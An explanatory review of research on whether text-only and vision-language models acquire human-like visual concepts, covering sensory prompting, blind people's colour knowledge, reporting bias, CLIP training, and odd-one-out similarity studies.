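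The researchers compared these vectors with those of two networks trained without language. DINOv2, trained only on images, received the pictures paired with the captions, and BEATs, trained only on sounds, received the recordings. For each caption, the researchers listed the ten nearest captions in the language model's space and the ten pictures or recordings nearest to the caption's counterpart in the other network's space. The score is the average share of items in one list whose counterparts appear in the other.

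The instruction to see raised the match with DINOv2 and lowered the match with BEATs, and the instruction to hear did the reverse. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, a dish of fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a sensory instruction, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing the dish, Qwen3 wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

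The sensory instructions raised the match only when the model wrote text in response. When Wang and colleagues read the vectors straight after the caption, before the model had written anything, the instructions lowered the match. Removing the sensory words from the model's text also lowered it, as did adding random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene. Sometimes the instruction led the model to the wrong subject. When asked to picture a map of Suess, a place on Mars, it wrote about Dr. Seuss instead.

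The practical benefit was small. In one test, Qwen3 answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures after reading only their captions, and telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. The alignment results also concern other networks, and DINOv2's space may differ from the human one, so moving closer to it does not guarantee moving closer to people. Even so, the experiment suggests that testing a text-only model with single words or short captions can underestimate what it has learned about how things look.

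### What people born blind learn about appearance

People blind from birth also have to learn about colour largely through language. They can feel the shape of a cup and smell a strawberry, but they can't perceive that the strawberry is red. Their knowledge of colour is therefore a useful guide to what language can convey about it.

Blind people know a good deal about colour. Blind adults judge orange and red similar to each other and different from blue and green. Many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, and *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan) reports that the statistics of language contain such associations. Blind people also understand which things have a typical colour. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), the US agency for vision research, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that blind and sighted people agree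 that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and on why.

Blind people's knowledge of what particular things look like is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each group, they counted how often each pair of animals shared a pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, and pigs and flamingos together as pink, but blind people formed no such groups.

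If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should do best on whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues checked this by asking the sighted participants to label their piles. They scored the labels higher when people used few words and agreed on them. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Colour was therefore the easiest property to describe, yet it was the one on which blind and sighted participants agreed least.

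Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red. The blind participants' mistakes fit this account, since half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most blind participants chose the giraffe, while most sighted participants chose the parrot.

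In the study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, Llama's errors look similar to those of blind people, with categories largely right and colours worst. That two such different learners both have trouble with colour makes it more plausible that language itself is a poor source for the colours of things, but does not prove it. Llama trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, and unlike blind people it has never touched anything.

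People can also infer an object's colours from its purpose. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. Individual blind people's estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people.

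GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of individual blind and sighted people. A finer comparison used the estimated difference in number of colours between two objects of the same shape, such as a fairy-tale book and a manual. For these differences, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they tested as trained only on text, but other researchers describe GPT-4 as trained on images too, so the result is weak evidence about what can be learned from text alone.

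### What writing leaves out

Writers rarely mention what their readers already know. This is called reporting bias, and it distorts the counts a model learns from. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. The text will then describe 9 bananas as yellow and 30 as green. A model that learned only from these descriptions would predict that bananas are usually green.

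Real models have other evidence, such as encyclopaedias, children's books and comparisons like "as yellow as a banana". Shwartz and Choi tested how much such evidence helps in a 2020 study that Abdou and colleagues summarise. They took every sentence in Wikipedia in which one of 11 colour words described a noun, hid the colour word and had language models guess it. The models partly succeeded but tended to over-generalise.

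Reporting bias could also explain the findings on animal colours. Kim and colleagues measured how easily sighted people describe colours when asked, which may differ from how often they mention them unprompted. They considered whether people rarely talk about animal colours but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, argued that the problem lies in the language blind people hear. The disagreement matters for text-only models because a larger model can learn the colours better only if they are in the text.

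People rarely describe other sensations in detail when they write. A cherry and a raspberry are both red, and more sentences calling them red do not help a reader tell the two shades apart. Sound may be even harder to capture. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 matched the sound network, BEATs, less well than it matched the image network. They suggest this is because BEATs responds to features such as rhythm and timbre, which correspond less directly to words. A version of BEATs trained further on labelled sounds matched Qwen3 much better.

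A learner can know a fact about appearance without using it to judge similarity. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but, as *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes, did not use colour to group them. Kim and colleagues add that even blind people who correctly say that bananas are yellow take colour into account less than sighted people do.

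The same may be true of Llama. Its vectors contained some information about every colour dimension, but a similarity score computed from whole vectors combines thousands of numbers, and the ones that encode colour may have little effect on it.

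## How training on images can change a language model's concepts

Training on images could teach a model the colours and textures that writers leave out, or lead it to rely more on what it has already learned from text. Either way, the training has to change the weights, the numbers that the model uses to process words. During training, a computer measures the error in the model's output, traces it back through the network to work out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers can freeze some weights, which stay the same even when the error is traced back through them. A photograph of a lemon can therefore affect how a model processes the word "lemon" only if the error is traced back to weights that also process words and those weights are not frozen.

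### Training two encoders on matching pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's pair of networks for matching pictures with captions. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Each training step uses a batch of N pictures with their captions, and adjusts both encoders so that a picture's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and further from the others. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets out the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. In slightly different notation, it is

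L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log Pᵢ(caption) + log Pᵢ(picture)]

Pᵢ(caption) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

Pᵢ(picture) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine between picture *i* and caption *j*. Pᵢ(caption) is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture *i* from the batch, and Pᵢ(picture) is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption *i*. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in cosine changes these probabilities. Apart from τ, SPoSE uses this kind of rule to turn similarities into odd-one-out choices.

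Suppose a batch contains two pictures, with the captions "a ripe strawberry" and "an unripe strawberry", and τ is 0.1. Each picture has a cosine of 0.6 with its own caption and 0.5 with the other. The probability of each correct match is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If training raises the first cosine to 0.7 and lowers the second to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the text encoder gave both captions the same vector, the loss could not fall below 0.69, however good the image encoder was. Training therefore pushes the text encoder to separate "ripe" from "unripe" in a way that fits the pictures.

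Most batches are easier than this one because a caption about a strawberry is usually contrasted with captions about buses and kitchens, which the text encoder can distinguish from it by category.

This method, called contrastive training, seems to change how words relate to one another. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested many encoders on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". CLIP's text encoders did worst of the text models, while its image encoders did best of the image models. The researchers suggest that training made each encoder more like the other.

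Many vision-language models that can hold a conversation use the image encoder from such a pair but not the text encoder. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, normally takes its image encoder from CLIP and its language model from elsewhere, so it leaves out the text encoder whose weights changed during training with images.

### Adding vision to a frozen language model

The simplest way to connect an image encoder to a language model is to put a small trainable network, called an adapter, between them. The adapter converts image features into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them as if they were text. MiniGPT-4, an early example, keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen. When the system describes a picture wrongly during training, the error signal passes back through the language model but changes only the adapter.

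Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *CogVLM*, kept the language model's original weights fixed and added a second set of weights to every layer. The added weights process only the image features, while text still goes through the original weights.

In both designs, image training cannot change the model's response to text alone. It changes only the added weights, which have nothing to process when the input contains no image. The output then depends only on the text and the language model's original weights, which image training leaves unchanged.

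The same goes for the vectors inside the network, and so for any concept space built from them. Such a pair can differ only if the test input includes images. If an experimenter tested the pair on just the word "strawberry", the design would guarantee finding no effect of image training, so the result would not show whether images can teach a model about strawberries.

The argument fails if the added weights also process text. Low-rank adapters, for example, unlike the adapters above, modify the language model's own weights, so they can change its response to any input. Developers may also freeze the language model in one stage of training and train it in the next. So whether a matched pair can differ on text depends on the full training recipe.

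### Training the whole model

Alibaba updated the language model itself when it trained Qwen2.5-VL on images. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) summarises the three stages of training. The developers first trained an image encoder with a CLIP-style objective. They then connected it to the text-only Qwen2.5 through an adapter and trained all three together to answer questions about images. The third stage prepared the model for long videos.

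Changing the language model's weights can also damage what it has learned from text. In the CogVLM study, researchers trained a language model on captioned pictures from the web and tracked its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After 2,500 steps, the score had dropped to 24.9%, about what guessing among four options would give.

Even when the training signal reaches the right weights, it may add little information about how things look. The error is calculated from the words of the answer. If a model is asked about the colour of a car in a photograph, it can reduce its error by getting better at reading the colour from the image features. This objective doesn't compare the model's vector for the word "strawberry" with a picture of a strawberry, whereas CLIP's objective compares captions with images. The word's vector may still change as a side effect, but only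 an experiment can show whether it does.

Joint training has no text-only stage. Meta's Chameleon converts each image into a sequence of codes and includes them in the same vocabulary as words. One network learns to predict sequences of both, so from the start of training, images can shape the weights that process words. This leaves researchers without an earlier, text-only version of the model for comparison.

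### Testing whether a model can picture what it reads

Singh and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of image training. A model with *weak multimodality* can answer questions about a picture but processes text exactly as the text-only model does. In a model with *strong multimodality*, training also aligns the representations of text with vision, and the model gets better at text tasks that are easier in visual form. A frozen language model can only achieve the weak kind. Singh and colleagues tested whether full training produces the strong kind.

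Their task was to count the rectangles and trapeziums that a short computer program would draw. The program listed the coordinates of every edge in random order, so a model had to work out which edges belonged together and what angles they formed. The shapes were easy to tell apart in the rendered image. The researchers gave the program to two text-only models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, and to the vision-language models built from them, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral.

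Without the image, the vision-language models did about as badly as the text-only ones, and far worse than with it. Giving the models worked examples or letting them reason before answering did not change this.

Singh and colleagues also looked for visual structure in the models' vectors. They trained simple classifiers to predict the number of shapes from the vectors for the program, and fitted linear maps to match those vectors with the vectors that DINOv2, the image-only network, produced for the rendered drawings. Both methods worked better on the trained models than on randomly initialised ones, but the vision-language models did no better than their text-only counterparts. The matching test gave the same result with photographs and ordinary captions, which are closer to the material of a concept space than lists of coordinates are.

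To test whether text had already taught the models as much visual structure as they could learn, the researchers tried a remedy called self-distillation. They made two copies of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen "teacher" that received the drawing and a trainable "student" that received only the program. Training adjusted the student so that its vector in every layer matched the teacher's at the point where the answer would begin. Neither copy received a question or the correct counts.

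The student then usually beat both the original vision-language model and the text-only one at counting shapes from text. It had trained on drawings with at most four shapes, but it kept its advantage on drawings with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the student's MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. The same program generator produced both the training and test drawings, so the student may have learned little beyond how to interpret this kind of program. Still, the result shows that the original model could have learned more, and that an objective aimed at text representations can change them where question answering did not.

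### Finding pictures inside word vectors

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, a study of Google's Gemma 3 4B, seems at first to contradict this. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the model's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. They then adjusted a plain grey image until its representation at that layer pointed in nearly the same direction as the resulting vector, and asked another model, GPT-5, what the image showed.

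They repeated this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons. The score for seasons is less impressive because GPT-5 was told the category and had only four seasons to choose from. Without such hints, it reliably recognised only animals. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer. Some of the images contained the written word for the concept.

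Recognition fell almost to zero in Gemma's middle layers. In a smaller test with animals, another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not show this drop. A failure is hard to interpret because the search may have missed a suitable image.

The successes show that a word and a picture of the same thing have similar representations inside Gemma, but not that image training changed the word's representation. An adapter could learn to give pictures of Jupiter representations close to the one the language model already had for "Jupiter", even with the language model frozen. Singh and colleagues compared their models with versions from before image training, but Wybitul and colleagues did not do this for Gemma, so the two findings are compatible.

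### When alignment scores stay high without an image

Other researchers measure how well a model connects words and pictures with a single score for the similarity between its image vectors and its text vectors. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) tested four such scores on 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They replaced the vectors from each model's adapter with random noise of the same length. The models' accuracy on questions about images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the scores barely distinguished noise from real images, and three of the four tended to be higher for noise.

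Image and text vectors point partly the same way because they pass through the same weights. In each layer, the same matrix stretches all its inputs more in some directions than in others, so even noise comes out pointing partly the same way as text. Similarly, putting the same strong red filter over two unrelated photographs would make them look more alike.

Wang, Wang and Ding found a better indicator in the directions that the image and text vectors share. Noise shared one direction with text very strongly and the next much less, whereas real images overlapped with text in several directions. Across the models, the median gap between the two strongest overlaps was 0.13 for real images and 0.32 for noise, and the gap was larger for noise in all 13 models. But an irrelevant photograph had a smaller gap (0.21) than noise, even though the models were slightly less accurate with the photograph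 (36.1%) than with noise (39.0%). Even the improved measure therefore detects picture-like structure, not whether the picture helps.

This result undermines claims based on the four scores alone, but it barely weakens the Gemma study. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the component that words have in common, and a direction shared by all inputs could not make an image recognisable as a tiger rather than a penguin. Singh and colleagues compared text vectors with those of DINOv2, a separate network. Comparisons between a model and people also avoid this problem, because the human judgements do not come from the model.

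### Whether words and pictures have the same structure

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the obstacle is in the data. If two photographs are similar but their captions are not, no rotation of one space can make it coincide with the other. In one of their examples, two pictures of city streets had a cosine of 0.96, while their captions had a cosine of only 0.44. In another, two captions about a small bird on a branch had a cosine of 0.97, while the cosine for the pictures was −0.06. The two cosines differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs in a large collection of captioned photographs.

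Across the whole collection, the typical difference between image and text cosines was 3.3 times as large as that between two text models. The figure was 11.2 when CLIP's text encoder was compared with an ordinary text model. Both of those read captions, so the content of pictures cannot explain the difference between them. A likelier reason is that CLIP's cosines cover a different range, which increases this measure even if the order of the similarities stays the same. The 3.3 figure is therefore not strong evidence of a difference in structure. A rank correlation of the kind used in RSA would avoid this problem because it compares only the order.

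The evidence from analogies does not have this problem. A linear map from one space to another exists only if every relation of the form "zebra = horse + stripes" in the first space also holds in the second. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. But many of the analogies are about countries and capitals, which pictures convey poorly, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts like strawberries and lemons.

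A linear map can also match a limited number of concepts by memorising them. The researchers therefore tested whether an adapter would work for concepts missing from its training. They connected a frozen image classifier to a small frozen language model, GPT-2, and removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the captioned pictures used to train the adapter. The classifier had learned all five from labelled images, and GPT-2's training text had included the words. Yet the combined model named the missing objects in 1.2% of test pictures, compared with 84.0% after training on the full data. More complex adapters did barely better.

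A LLaVA model with seven billion parameters scored 21.5% after training on the filtered data, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data, although the filter may have missed some relevant pictures. It described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe. LLaVA's language model still contained knowledge of zebras, and the answer suggests that the image features conveyed the stripes, but the model usually failed to connect the two, as the zebra argument requires.

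All of this is consistent with the finding about Gemma. Gideoni and colleagues compared separately trained networks, or tested whether an adapter could extend to new concepts. Gemma had already trained on images with text, and probably saw plenty of animals. The two studies would conflict only if Gemma's vectors yielded recognisable pictures of things missing from its image training. Gideoni and colleagues also accept that separately trained networks may match in part, as He and colleagues found.

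### Changes in how models handle text

Two other studies from 2026 did find that image training changes what a model does with text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. The image-trained Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for the text-only Qwen3-8B.

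To find out why, they trained a small network on a similar task with coloured shapes. After training on text descriptions of up to eight shapes, it scored 37.2% on longer lists. They then continued its training with pictures of the shapes and later brought text back in, again with no more than eight shapes. Its score on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Part of the gain may have come from the longer inputs that pictures produce, but padding the text with blank tokens raised the score only to 57.5%.

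The text-only network had learned to find a shape by its place in the list. Pictures made this shortcut unreliable, so the network learned to look for the shape itself. It could then answer more questions about red triangles without having learned anything new about red. Buzeta and colleagues found a similar shift from using position to using content in the Qwen models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, make a claim that is closer to contradicting Singh and colleagues. They calculated the direction **v** that separates a model's average text vector from its average image vector. While the model worked on text, they removed that direction from each of its internal vectors **h**:

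**h** → **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**

In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about navigating a grid described in words, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. Removing random directions did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses representations shaped by vision even when it reads only text.

They argue that image training created this dependence in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered its score by only 2.0 points. That comparison is weak because the two networks learned their vectors separately, so a direction that matters in one may mean nothing in the other. Qwen2.5-VL allows a better test because it was built from the text-only Qwen2.5. When the researchers removed Qwen2.5-VL's direction from Qwen2.5, performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks.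 The text-only model therefore already relied on something similar before any image training.

Singh et al. and Zhang et al. disagree about whether these models think visually about text, but their measurements can both be right. Removing a direction shows that a model depends on it, but doesn't show that training on images improved the model's performance. A model's spatial reasoning could come to depend on a direction that images strengthened, without the model counting shapes any more accurately.

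The work on retrieval makes comparisons of concept spaces harder to interpret. If a vision-language model gives more human-like similarity judgements than its text-only counterpart, it may have learned how things look, or it may just have become better at keeping track of the items in the prompt. Unlike new visual knowledge, better tracking should improve judgements about smell as much as those about colour, and it should help most in long prompts.

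## Object concepts in odd-one-out judgements

People compare photographs of everyday objects partly by colour and shape, so the THINGS odd-one-out task should favour models that have learned from images. Du and colleagues ran the task on the text-only GPT-3.5 and the vision-language Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They had each model judge the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged, then used SPoSE to turn each model's choices into a concept space.

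GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a definition from Google, Wikipedia or the electronic dictionary WordNet. The definitions describe a kind of object in general, so they leave out details specific to each object's photograph. Gemini received the three photographs side by side. Both models had to answer before giving their reasons. When Gemini gave no judgement because it flagged a photograph as possibly sensitive, the researchers substituted another image.

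SPoSE began with 100 dimensions for each model. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the 66 dimensions with the largest total weights, to match the number in the human space. The equal numbers are therefore not a finding, though in all three spaces the predictions had stopped improving by about 60 dimensions.

| | People (photographs) | Gemini Pro Vision (photographs) | GPT-3.5 (definitions) |
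|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the space predicts | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Share of the way from guessing to the ceiling | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Objects placed in the right category | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

Gemini's space correctly predicted 63.4% of Gemini's own choices on triplets left out of the fit. This figure does not measure how often Gemini chose as people did, and a model with regular judgements quite unlike people's could score just as high. Gemini also answered more consistently than GPT-3.5, which raised the ceiling on how well its choices could be predicted. Relative to the range between chance and each model's ceiling, the two spaces predict their models' choices equally well.

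The count of matching dimensions does compare the models with people, and Gemini has the most matches. But the threshold for a match is lenient. A correlation of 0.4 is enough, which leaves 84% of the variation unexplained, and one human dimension can match several in a model. For example, people had a single dimension for fluids, while Gemini had separate ones for containers and drinks.

GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini at categorising objects. For each of 1,112 objects, the researchers averaged the positions of the other objects in each of 18 categories and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. The definitions probably helped GPT-3.5, because many of them name the category or come close, whereas Gemini had to recognise it from a picture. For example, the THINGS definitions that Studdiford and colleagues reprint describe a badger as a mammal and a banjo as a stringed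 instrument.

### Which dimensions the models shared with people

Ten of the researchers looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and suggested a word or two to describe it. The lead authors then chose a label. This table gives a selection of the labels, slightly shortened.

| Property | People | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | white, red, black, green, yellow, orange, sand-coloured | colourful, green (mixed with plants) | none |
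| Shape | round, tubular, spherical, curved, long and thin, flat | round, elongated, flat | rod-like, flat, spiny |
| Texture and pattern | grainy, fluffy, coarse pattern, fine pattern | grainy, coarse pattern, fine pattern | grainy, fluffy |
| Arrangement | grid-like, repetitive, many things | repetitive, stacked, side by side, many small things | none |
| Animals | animals | animals, insects, birds, sea creatures | wild animals, livestock, insects, birds, sea creatures |
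| Food and drink | food, drinks, desserts | food, fruit, vegetables, drinks, juice | dishes, fruit, vegetables, desserts, nuts, cereals, condiments, frozen treats, hot drinks |

The colour row is the most surprising, because Gemini was given a photograph of every object and still had no separate dimension for red, white or black. Green stayed mixed with plants, as in the smaller human dataset, even though Gemini made 4.7 million judgements.

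The two models differ less on shape than Du and colleagues suggest. They describe GPT-3.5 as lacking sensory dimensions such as colour or shape, but their own labels for its dimensions include rod-like, flat and spiny. Definitions often mention shape, as when the one for a knitting needle describes a slender rod with pointed ends.

Gemini's clearest gain is in arrangement, but this may reflect the photographs more than the concepts, since a picture of beans may show a hundred of them while a definition describes one. The labels for these dimensions are also the least certain. When the researchers asked a later Gemini model to name the dimensions from the pictures, they judged its labels inconsistent with their own for 24 of Gemini Pro Vision's dimensions and 12 of GPT-3.5's. The 24 include every shape, texture and arrangement dimension listed for Gemini in the table. For example, the later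 model labelled the "round" dimension as obsolete technology and the "repetitive" dimension as second-hand goods. The researchers attribute the inconsistencies to that model's weakness at abstraction. They may be right, but the dimensions that seem to come from Gemini's image training most need a second set of human labels.

GPT-3.5's space has finer categories where the human space has perceptual properties. It separates wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. It also needs only 3 to 8 dimensions per object to reach 95–99% of the full space's accuracy, while the human space needs 7 to 13. The researchers attribute the lower number to GPT-3.5's lack of visual input, but Gemini had visual input and needed only 2 to 10.

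In one example, people picked the odd one out by redness and GPT-3.5 did not. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to focus on "red" or "color", its choice matched the human one. GPT-3.5 evidently had enough information about the colours of those objects but did not use it unprompted.

Such hints do not work reliably. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, a 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory, researchers identified the human dimension that most influenced people's choice in each triplet. They then told the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to reason about that dimension alone. The four-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 49.0% of triplets with this hint and 53.4% without it.

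### How much the pictures in the test contributed

GPT-3.5 and Gemini differ in many ways besides training history, so comparing them cannot show why Gemini has extra dimensions. Du and colleagues ran two further checks that narrow the possibilities.

They had the vision-language model LLaVA write a detailed description of each photograph, and gave these descriptions to the text-only Llama 3.1 in place of the definitions. The similarities between Llama's vectors correlated at 0.53 with the human similarities for 48 objects, up from 0.49 with the definitions. SPoSE also found dimensions for colour, texture and spatial layout that were absent when Llama read definitions. Llama's weights had not changed, and the visual information, though it came from a model trained on images, reached Llama as text. At least some of the colour information missing from GPT-3.5's space may therefore be missing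 only because the definitions leave it out. However, the gain of 0.04 is small, so image training may still have a real effect.

The other check compares Llama 3.1 with Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's judgements matched people better, but its vectors matched slightly worse. The vectors are a poor guide here because the researchers took Qwen2-VL's from its image encoder, before the language model had processed anything. They reflect how the encoder arranges pictures and don't measure how image training affected the language model's concepts. The judgements do involve the language model, but they combine the effects of image training and of seeing the photographs. Giving Qwen2-VL the definitions would help to separate these effects.

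A comparison with brain scans has the same problem. Du and colleagues used scans of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes, and applied RSA to small regions across the brain. Gemini's space matched the brain about 85% as well as the human space did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures rose to nearly 100% for Gemini and about 90% for GPT-3.5.

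The scenes were not THINGS photographs, and no system had judged them, so the researchers used CLIP's image and text features to estimate where each scene would fall on the 66 dimensions. Even the comparison for GPT-3.5 therefore relied on a network trained on pictures. Xu and colleagues avoided this step in their study of Llama 3 70B by using the model's vectors for definitions of the objects people saw in the scanner. Those vectors predicted activity across the brain's visual areas, but a space built from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity in the early areas, which process simple visual features.

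### Newer models on the same human choices

The 2026 follow-up directly measured the models' agreement with people, using about 454,000 human judgements of the THINGS photographs. All the vision-language models saw the photographs. The results depended heavily on whether a model had to answer immediately or could first reason step by step.

| Qwen3-VL version | Answer at once | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
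| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |

Changing the prompt raised the models' scores by up to 18 percentage points. When the models had to answer immediately, they did only slightly better than guessing, even though they had been trained on images and were given the photographs. Du and colleagues also had their models answer before explaining, so their results may understate how human-like the models' judgements could be.

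On a sixth of the judgements, two other vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, reached 56.6% and 55.8% after reasoning. Among text-only models, the vectors of Llama 3 70B predicted 52.4% of human choices from definitions alone, and Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, reached 52.0%. The noise ceiling is 68.7%. The gap of a few points does not measure the value of images, because these text-only models are much larger than most of the vision-language models, and predicting choices from a model's vectors is a different test from asking it for answers. Still, the gap is small given that the vision-language models could see the photographs people had judged.

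The gap is wider on the 48-object similarity table, where the order of the choices matters less than the overall structure. Qwen2.5-VL correlated with people at 0.73 and Centaur at 0.65. Du and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.70, for Qwen2.5-VL's predecessor.

The follow-up also trained the models on human choices paired with written reasons that mentioned the dimension behind each choice. Agreement rose to between 56% and 57% for the three Qwen3-VL models and to 59.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose correlation on the 48 objects rose to 0.81. These models could already process the photographs, so part of what they lacked was probably information about which properties people attend to. More captioned pictures would not necessarily provide that information.

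### When people judge words instead of photographs

Besides showing an object's colour, a photograph settles which sense of its name is meant. A model that reads only the name does not have this help. Studdiford and colleagues gave their models bare names, and found that the more meanings a name had, the further the object tended to be from its place in the human space. (They found no independent gain from image training, but their human space also came from photographs.)

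Definitions do not always solve the problem. In the reprinted list, "honeypot" is categorised as a container but defined as a South African shrub, and "beanbag" is categorised as furniture but defined as a small cloth bag that people throw in games. If GPT-3.5 was given the same definitions, it was comparing a shrub with other objects where people probably saw a pot.

A fairer comparison would use judgements from people who also read words, which *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) provides. Its 1,322 participants read a word and chose which of two others was more similar to it, and each of 2,555 triplets received at least 17 judgements. The study scores a language model by how often it agrees with the majority. This score is easy to interpret but ignores how divided participants were. As in the strawberry example, a model can agree with every majority and still lack a colour dimension.

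Text-only models do well on another set of word judgements. Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with SimLex-999, in which people rated the similarity of 999 pairs of words, and found a correlation of 0.78. FastText's correlation was 0.46. The raters may have pictured the objects, but they saw no photographs whose colours could influence their ratings.

None of this shows how much the photographs matter, because the word and photograph datasets cover different items. To find out, researchers would need judgements of the same triplets as words and as photographs. If people relied much less on colour when they read "strawberry", "lemon" and "fire engine" than when they saw them, part of the apparent deficit of text-only models would disappear. Having several photographs of each object would also help researchers separate what people think of strawberries in general from what they noticed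 in one picture. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used a dataset with three photographs for each of 48 kinds of object, though only 20 people had judged the similarities.

Odd-one-out judgements also depend on the instructions. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups picked odd ones out from the same 190 object concepts. One group judged by visible properties such as size, colour and shape, another by function and use, and a third by where people would find the objects. Data like these allow a more specific prediction about image training, which should improve the match with the first group much more than with the second. The usual THINGS instructions leave the criterion open, so a score based on them combines all three criteria.

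### Whether a model's concepts stay the same across tasks

A model's answers can be called its concept space only if different tasks recover roughly the same structure. In 2023, Suresh and colleagues found that people's judgements of 30 tools and reptiles had roughly the same structure across three tasks, and they gave the same tasks to GPT-3. The human tasks all used words. In the triplet task, 18 people each judged 200 times which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.

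GPT-3 listed features of each item, then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of the 30 items and the 580 features it had produced. It also judged the same triplets as the human participants and rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of items. The table gives the percentage of variation in distances that each of GPT-3's spaces shared with each human space.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
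|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 looks about as similar to people as human results on one task are to those on another when judged by its feature lists, but barely similar when judged by its pair ratings. Its pair ratings also shared less than half their variation with its feature lists and triplets, although the feature lists and triplets agreed fairly well with each other (72%). Letting models reason before answering brought some of them closer to people, but it made results more consistent across tasks in only some models.

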